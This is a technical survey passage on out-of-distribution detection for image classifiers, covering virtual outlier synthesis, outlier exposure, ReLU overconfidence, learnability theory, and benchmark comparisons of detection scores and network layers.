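The best layers to monitor depend on whether the anomalies are near or far. On CIFAR-100, monitoring only the second-to-last layer gave an AUC of 83.5% on far anomalies and 79.6% on near ones. Adding the last four convolutional layers raised the AUC to 89.9% on far anomalies but lowered it to 76.2% on near ones. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that earlier layers respond to edges and textures, which differ from the training data in far anomalies but are much the same in near ones. For near anomalies, the extra limits therefore mostly add noise.

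## Synthetic outliers in out-of-distribution detection

Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) changes how a network is trained, unlike activation boxes, which monitor a classifier without changing it. VOS generates artificial outliers in the network's feature space and trains the network to score them as unfamiliar. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *VOS*, mainly for object detectors, which find and label each object in a photograph. In their example, a driving system trained on cars and stop signs confidently gives a moose one of the labels it was trained on. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, traces such mistakes to ordinary training, which minimises errors on the training distribution and does not account for inputs from outside it.

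### Drawing outliers from the edge of each class

VOS takes its features from the network's second-to-last layer, which has far fewer dimensions than the image. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class $k$, with a separate mean $\hat\mu_k$ for each class and one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ shared by all classes. The features change during training, so VOS keeps re-estimating the means and covariance from 1,000 recent objects of each class.

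A virtual outlier for class $k$ is a random draw $v$ from that class's Gaussian whose density is below a small threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{m/2}|\hat\Sigma|^{1/2}}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12(v-\hat\mu_k)^{\mathsf T}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(v-\hat\mu_k)\right)<\varepsilon,$$

where $m$ is the number of features. Instead of choosing $\varepsilon$ directly, Du and colleagues draw 10,000 points per class and keep the one with the lowest density.

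With two features, the lowest-density draw is typically about 4.3 standard deviations from the centre, while half of all draws are within 1.2. With 1,000 features, nearly all draws are about 31.6 standard deviations from the centre, and the lowest-density draw is only 8% further out, at about 34.3. Virtual outliers therefore lie just outside the bulk of the normal data.

The rule checks an outlier's density only under its own class, so with two features, an outlier from one class could land in the middle of another. This is very unlikely with hundreds of features, because a random offset rarely points towards another class.

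### Training on the virtual outliers

The network gives an input $x$ a score $f_k(x)$ for each class, which it then converts into probabilities. VOS combines the scores into a single number, the energy:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k} e^{f_k(x)}.$$

A high score for any class makes the energy low. For example, scores of 6, 1 and 0 give an energy of −6.0, while three scores of −3 give an energy of 1.9. Adding the same constant to every score changes the energy but not the class probabilities, so ordinary classifier training does not fix the energy. VOS can therefore push normal objects towards low energy and virtual outliers towards high energy without necessarily changing how the network classifies normal objects. The additional loss is

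$$L=\mathbb E_{v}\,\log\!\left(1+e^{-\phi(E(v))}\right)+\mathbb E_{x}\,\log\!\left(1+e^{\phi(E(x))}\right),$$

where $v$ runs over virtual outliers, $x$ over normal objects, and $\phi$ is a small network that learns to rescale the energy. (An earlier formula in the paper has the two conditions the wrong way round.) Training minimises the usual object-detection loss plus a multiple of $L$. The finished detector gives each object a score of $1/(1+e^{\phi(E)})$ and flags it if the score is below a threshold, typically one that 95% of normal objects pass.

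### Results on photographs

Du and colleagues trained detectors on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and on a set of driving scenes. They took anomalies from the COCO and OpenImages collections, after removing images that contained known classes. The table shows miss rates at a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Method in Du and colleagues | Everyday, COCO | Everyday, OpenImages | Driving, COCO | Driving, OpenImages |
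|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 71.0% | 73.1% | 80.9% | 79.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.5% | 96.3% | 57.7% | 60.2% |
| Energy, no outliers | 56.9% | 58.7% | 60.1% | 55.0% |
| CSI (self-supervised) | 59.9% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 37.1% |
| VOS | 47.5% | 51.3% | 44.3% | 35.5% |

VOS beat every other method, but it still missed about half the anomalies in everyday photographs. On driving scenes, it led CSI by less than three percentage points, and the standard deviation between runs was about two points.

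The Mahalanobis distance method also fits a Gaussian to each class, but on everyday photographs it did no better than flagging 5% of objects at random. Fitting Gaussians this way was more useful for generating training points than for detecting anomalies directly.

On CIFAR-10 photographs, VOS missed 24.9% of anomalies with one network, compared with 27.3% for the best alternative, and 22.5% with another, compared with 23.1%. Classification accuracy barely changed, from 94.8% to 94.7%.

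### Real images as outliers

Outlier exposure trains on real images from other sources. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tune a classifier to minimise

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x'}\left[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\right],$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, $x$ is a normal image with label $y$, and $x'$ is an outlier. The second term is lowest when the network gives an outlier equal probability for every class. With ten classes, an outlier should therefore get 10% for each, and the detector flags inputs whose highest probability is low.

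For CIFAR-10, the outliers came from a collection of 80 million small web images. At a detection rate of 95%, the false alarm rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100. The method also helped a density model that gave images of house numbers higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photographs it was trained on, as some normalising flows do. The model's AUC for detecting house numbers rose from 15.8% to 75.8%.

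One objection to training on outliers is that it abandons one-class training. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call access to anomalies during training a strong assumption. Du and colleagues write that a sufficiently diverse set of outliers can be very hard to obtain, and that someone has to remove any images of normal classes from it.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that their training outliers and test anomalies come from separate data sets, and that they did not tune the method to the test anomalies. The network therefore has to generalise to new kinds of anomaly. For example, a house-number classifier trained on natural images as outliers became better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs.

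Outlier exposure does not need examples of the anomalies it must detect, but it still needs more than normal data. In effect, it replaces the uniform reference measure with a distribution of web images. This is a far better guess about which anomalies a photograph classifier will receive, since uniformly random pixels look like static. But an engineer who monitors a jet engine may have no large collection of unrelated vibration recordings to use this way.

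The diversity of the outliers also matters. Exposing a CIFAR-100 classifier to the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as outliers hardly improved detection. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, increasing the number of outlier classes from 10 to 30 raised average precision from 78.5% to 85.1%, and using 50 classes raised it only slightly more, to 85.3%.

Du also describes a method that picks out likely outliers from unlabelled data, which a deployed system can collect. Another chapter of the thesis uses diffusion models to generate outliers as images instead of feature vectors.

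### How close the outliers should be

Outliers near the normal data are more useful for training because points that the network already scores correctly contribute little to the gradient. In VOS, the gradient of an outlier's loss with respect to its score $\phi$ has magnitude $1/(1+e^{\phi})$. This is 0.5 for an outlier on the boundary, where $\phi=0$, but only 0.007 for one that the network already rejects with $\phi=5$. When there are many features, uniform outliers mostly fall far from the data, so they do little to tighten the boundary once the network rejects them.

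However, outliers can also be too close. The table compares sources of outliers for everyday photographs, with anomalies from COCO.

| Source of outliers in Du and colleagues | AUC |
|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 83.7% |
| Random background regions of the training photographs | 66.0% |
| Features of normal objects with added noise | 68.0% |
| Images from a generative network | 83.7% |
| Gaussian noise in feature space | 86.0% |
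| Edges of the class Gaussians (VOS) | 88.7% |
| Real photographs (outlier exposure) | 90.2% |

Using normal features with added noise as outliers gave a much worse detector than using no outliers. These noisy features can be almost identical to normal data, so training the network to reject them also trains it to reject normal objects. Pure noise did surprisingly well, only 2.7 points behind VOS. Real photographs did best, but they came from OpenImages, whose everyday scenes probably resemble those in COCO more than most anomalies would.

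*BOOD* (2025) generates informative outliers at the boundaries between classes. It takes the features of a normal image and moves them step by step in the direction that increases the classifier's error. When the predicted class changes, it takes a fixed number of further steps and turns the result into an image. Too many further steps could carry the features into the middle of the neighbouring class.

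When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest anomalies but became slightly worse on images of noise.

### Confidence far from the training data

Training on outliers near the data does not constrain the network in distant regions, where it has to extrapolate. Most image classifiers use the ReLU function, $\max(0,z)$, or a close relative. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that such networks become arbitrarily confident as inputs move farther away in almost any direction.

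A ReLU network divides input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each one. An input that moves away from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the class scores change at constant rates. If there are two classes and the higher score exceeds the other by 1 for each unit of distance $\alpha$, the network's confidence is $1/(1+e^{-\alpha})$, which is 73% at a distance of 1 and 99.995% at a distance of 10. The proof that confidence approaches 100% requires only that no two classes have identical rates of change in these outer regions, which is almost always true of a trained network.

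Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and an input cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. A network can still assign very high confidence to images within those bounds that are unlike the training data. They also show that a network built from Gaussian functions centered on training points gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. Kernel SVDD with a Gaussian kernel rejects distant inputs for a similar reason, since the kernel values approach zero with distance.

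VOS has the same problem even though it uses energy. If its class scores are proportional to the features, doubling a feature vector changes scores of 6, 1 and 0 to 12, 2 and 0. The energy falls from −6 to −12, so the input looks even more normal unless $\phi$ has learned to treat the lower energy as less normal. In a two-dimensional illustration by Du and colleagues, training with virtual outliers made the classifier less confident far from the data. But the loss does not guarantee this, because no training points lie there.

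To cover regions far from the training data, Hein and colleagues train the classifier on noise images. Half are training images with their pixels scrambled, half are random pixels, and all are then smoothed. When the classifier was trained to give equal class probabilities on these images, its confidence was still high at nearby points. They therefore search around each noise image, changing each pixel by up to 0.3, and train on the point they find with the highest confidence. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and also lowered it on unrelated images, with similar classification accuracy.

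Hendrycks and colleagues tried using training images distorted by noise as outliers, but the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other anomalies. The two results are compatible, since a network can become less confident far from the training data without getting better at detecting realistic anomalies. Noise and natural images cover different unseen regions, so a designer may need both.

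### When detection is learnable

Learning theory asks whether any algorithm could succeed with normal data alone. Fang and colleagues consider a family of possible situations $D$, each with its own distributions of normal data and anomalies. Detection is learnable if some algorithm $A$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E_S\!\left[R_D(A(S))-\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}R_D(h)\right]\le\epsilon(n)\quad\text{for every } D,$$

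where $S$ is a sample of $n$ normal inputs, $R_D$ is the expected error, $\mathcal H$ is the set of available detectors, and $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The algorithm must therefore approach the best available detector in every situation without knowing which one it faces.

This is impossible if the family includes every situation, because normal data and anomalies may overlap. Suppose one input makes up 10% of normal data and 50% of anomalies. If 1% of all inputs are anomalies, accepting it misclassifies 0.5% of all inputs and flagging it misclassifies 9.9%. If half of all inputs are anomalies, accepting it misclassifies 25% and flagging it 5%. The best decision is therefore opposite in the two cases, even though the training data are the same. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUC, which does not depend on how common anomalies are.

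They prove that ruling out overlap does not make detection learnable if detectors can accept infinitely many inputs and $\mathcal H$ has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how many points the detectors in $\mathcal H$ can label in every possible way, and in ordinary supervised learning a finite value usually makes learning possible.

When in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn to separate them only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{1888}$ possible greyscale images with 784 pixels and 256 shades, so finiteness alone gives no useful guarantee for a sample of realistic size.

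A gap between normal data and anomalies helps much more. If the gap has a known minimum width and the input space is closed and bounded, a nearest-neighbour detector approaches perfect accuracy as the sample grows. Detection is also learnable when the family contains finitely many distributions of normal data and each has a single detector that is nearly optimal both on that data and on every possible anomaly distribution. Fang and colleagues leave the detection of anomalies close to the normal data as an open question and conclude that no detector will work everywhere.

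*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, January 2025) distinguishes between uniform and non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires one sample size that is enough for every situation in the family. Non-uniform learnability lets the algorithm keep drawing data until it is ready to stop, so it can use more data in harder situations. The table summarises the paper's results for two or more features.

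| Assumptions in Garov and Chaudhuri | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | impossible | impossible |
| Gap of known size | possible | possible if the normal region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and a smooth density for normal data or anomalies | possible | possible if the normal region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, convex normal region | impossible | impossible |
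| No overlap, convex normal region, normal data have a density | possible | impossible |

The first row strengthens the earlier impossibility result and disproves a conjecture from the 2022 version of Fang and colleagues' work. Suppose normal data are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A successful algorithm must eventually stop and accept nearly the whole interval. Now suppose normal data take only a vast number of separate values in that interval. The sample would be almost the same, so the algorithm would again accept nearly the whole interval. If the anomalies all lay at another value between the normal ones, it would probably miss every anomaly.

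Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that if a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs are anomalies, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every situation without overlap. With 10% anomalies, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting every input.

When there is a gap of width $\tau$, their algorithm accepts everything within $\tau$ of a training point, which is positive selection with radius $\tau$. It never accepts an anomaly, and its false alarm rate falls as the training points fill the normal region. However, filling that region can take an enormous sample. Dividing the region into cells no more than $\tau$ across and getting a training point in each is enough to guarantee coverage. For the unit square with $\tau=0.5$, nine cells are enough. For a 41-dimensional unit cube with the same $\tau$, a regular grid needs about $10^{46}$ cells, although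 real data usually fill far less of the space.

The results for smooth densities are new for near anomalies. If the anomalies' density cannot change faster than a known rate and is zero at every normal point, few anomalies can lie very close to a training point, so the algorithm can accept small spheres around the training data without letting in many anomalies. If the normal density is smooth instead, the algorithm estimates it and accepts the regions where the estimate is high enough.

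For convex regions, the algorithm accepts the convex hull of the training points. This fails if nearly all normal data lie on the edge of a circle, because the hull of any finite sample includes only the sampled points on that edge and excludes the rest. If the data have a density, the edge has probability zero, and the hull covers almost all normal data as the sample grows.

Neither paper's theory covers outlier exposure, which adds information about anomalies. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a gap between the two classes.

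### Comparisons of current detectors

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), which builds on VOS, argues that near anomalies, such as an unseen breed of a familiar animal, are a more critical test than far ones.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 ways of scoring a classifier's outputs or features. They trained a convolutional network, VGG-13, in three ways on each of four image sets, and also fine-tuned a vision transformer. They ran each combination of network and training method with five random seeds and tested it on six collections of anomalies. They divided the anomalies into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the normal images in the feature space of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

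Which scores did best depended on the network and how far the anomalies were from the normal data. On VGG-13, energy and the highest raw class score did best on near anomalies, while scores based on class centres or decision boundaries became more competitive on more distant ones. On the transformer, no type of score dominated on near anomalies. For the middle group, the error in reconstructing an input's features from the main patterns in normal features was among the best scores on three of the four image sets. None of the 22 scores involves training on outliers, so the study does not show how VOS or outlier exposure would compare.

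Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict, without using any anomalies, which scores would work well for a new network. Their predictor uses eight measurements of the network's features, such as how evenly the class averages are spaced. They fitted it on VGG-13 and applied it to another convolutional network, ResNet-18, where it shortlisted about eight of the 22 scores for each model. The table shows how much worse the best shortlisted score was than the best of all 22, using AUGRC, an error measure averaged over thresholds.

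| Anomalies | Best fixed score | Random shortlist of the same size | Predicted shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Middle | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

The paper emphasises a reduction of 55% to 80% relative to the best fixed score. But this compares the best of eight shortlisted scores with a single score, which favours the shortlist, and a user would still have to choose among the eight. Compared with a random shortlist, the reduction is 36% for near and middle anomalies and 65% for far ones. On fine-tuned transformers and a set of 47 ImageNet models, a random shortlist did about as well as the predicted one.

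The choice of layer also matters. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, examined seven types of pretrained vision network and found that the final layer was usually the best single layer. Averaging scores from several layers helped some networks, especially CLIP. With ImageNet classes as normal data, their method reduced one CLIP model's average miss rate at 5% false alarms from 42.3% to 30.7%, compared with 33.1% for the best earlier method that needed no training. The miss rate fell from 57.3% to 25.5% on textures but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on one set of scenes.

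They choose the layers using only normal images, picking the combination whose scores are most concentrated. On its own, this criterion would allow the same collapse as Deep SVDD's objective, because scores are most concentrated when every input gets the same one. Always including the final layer makes collapse unlikely, but the criterion still does not measure how the chosen layers score anomalies.
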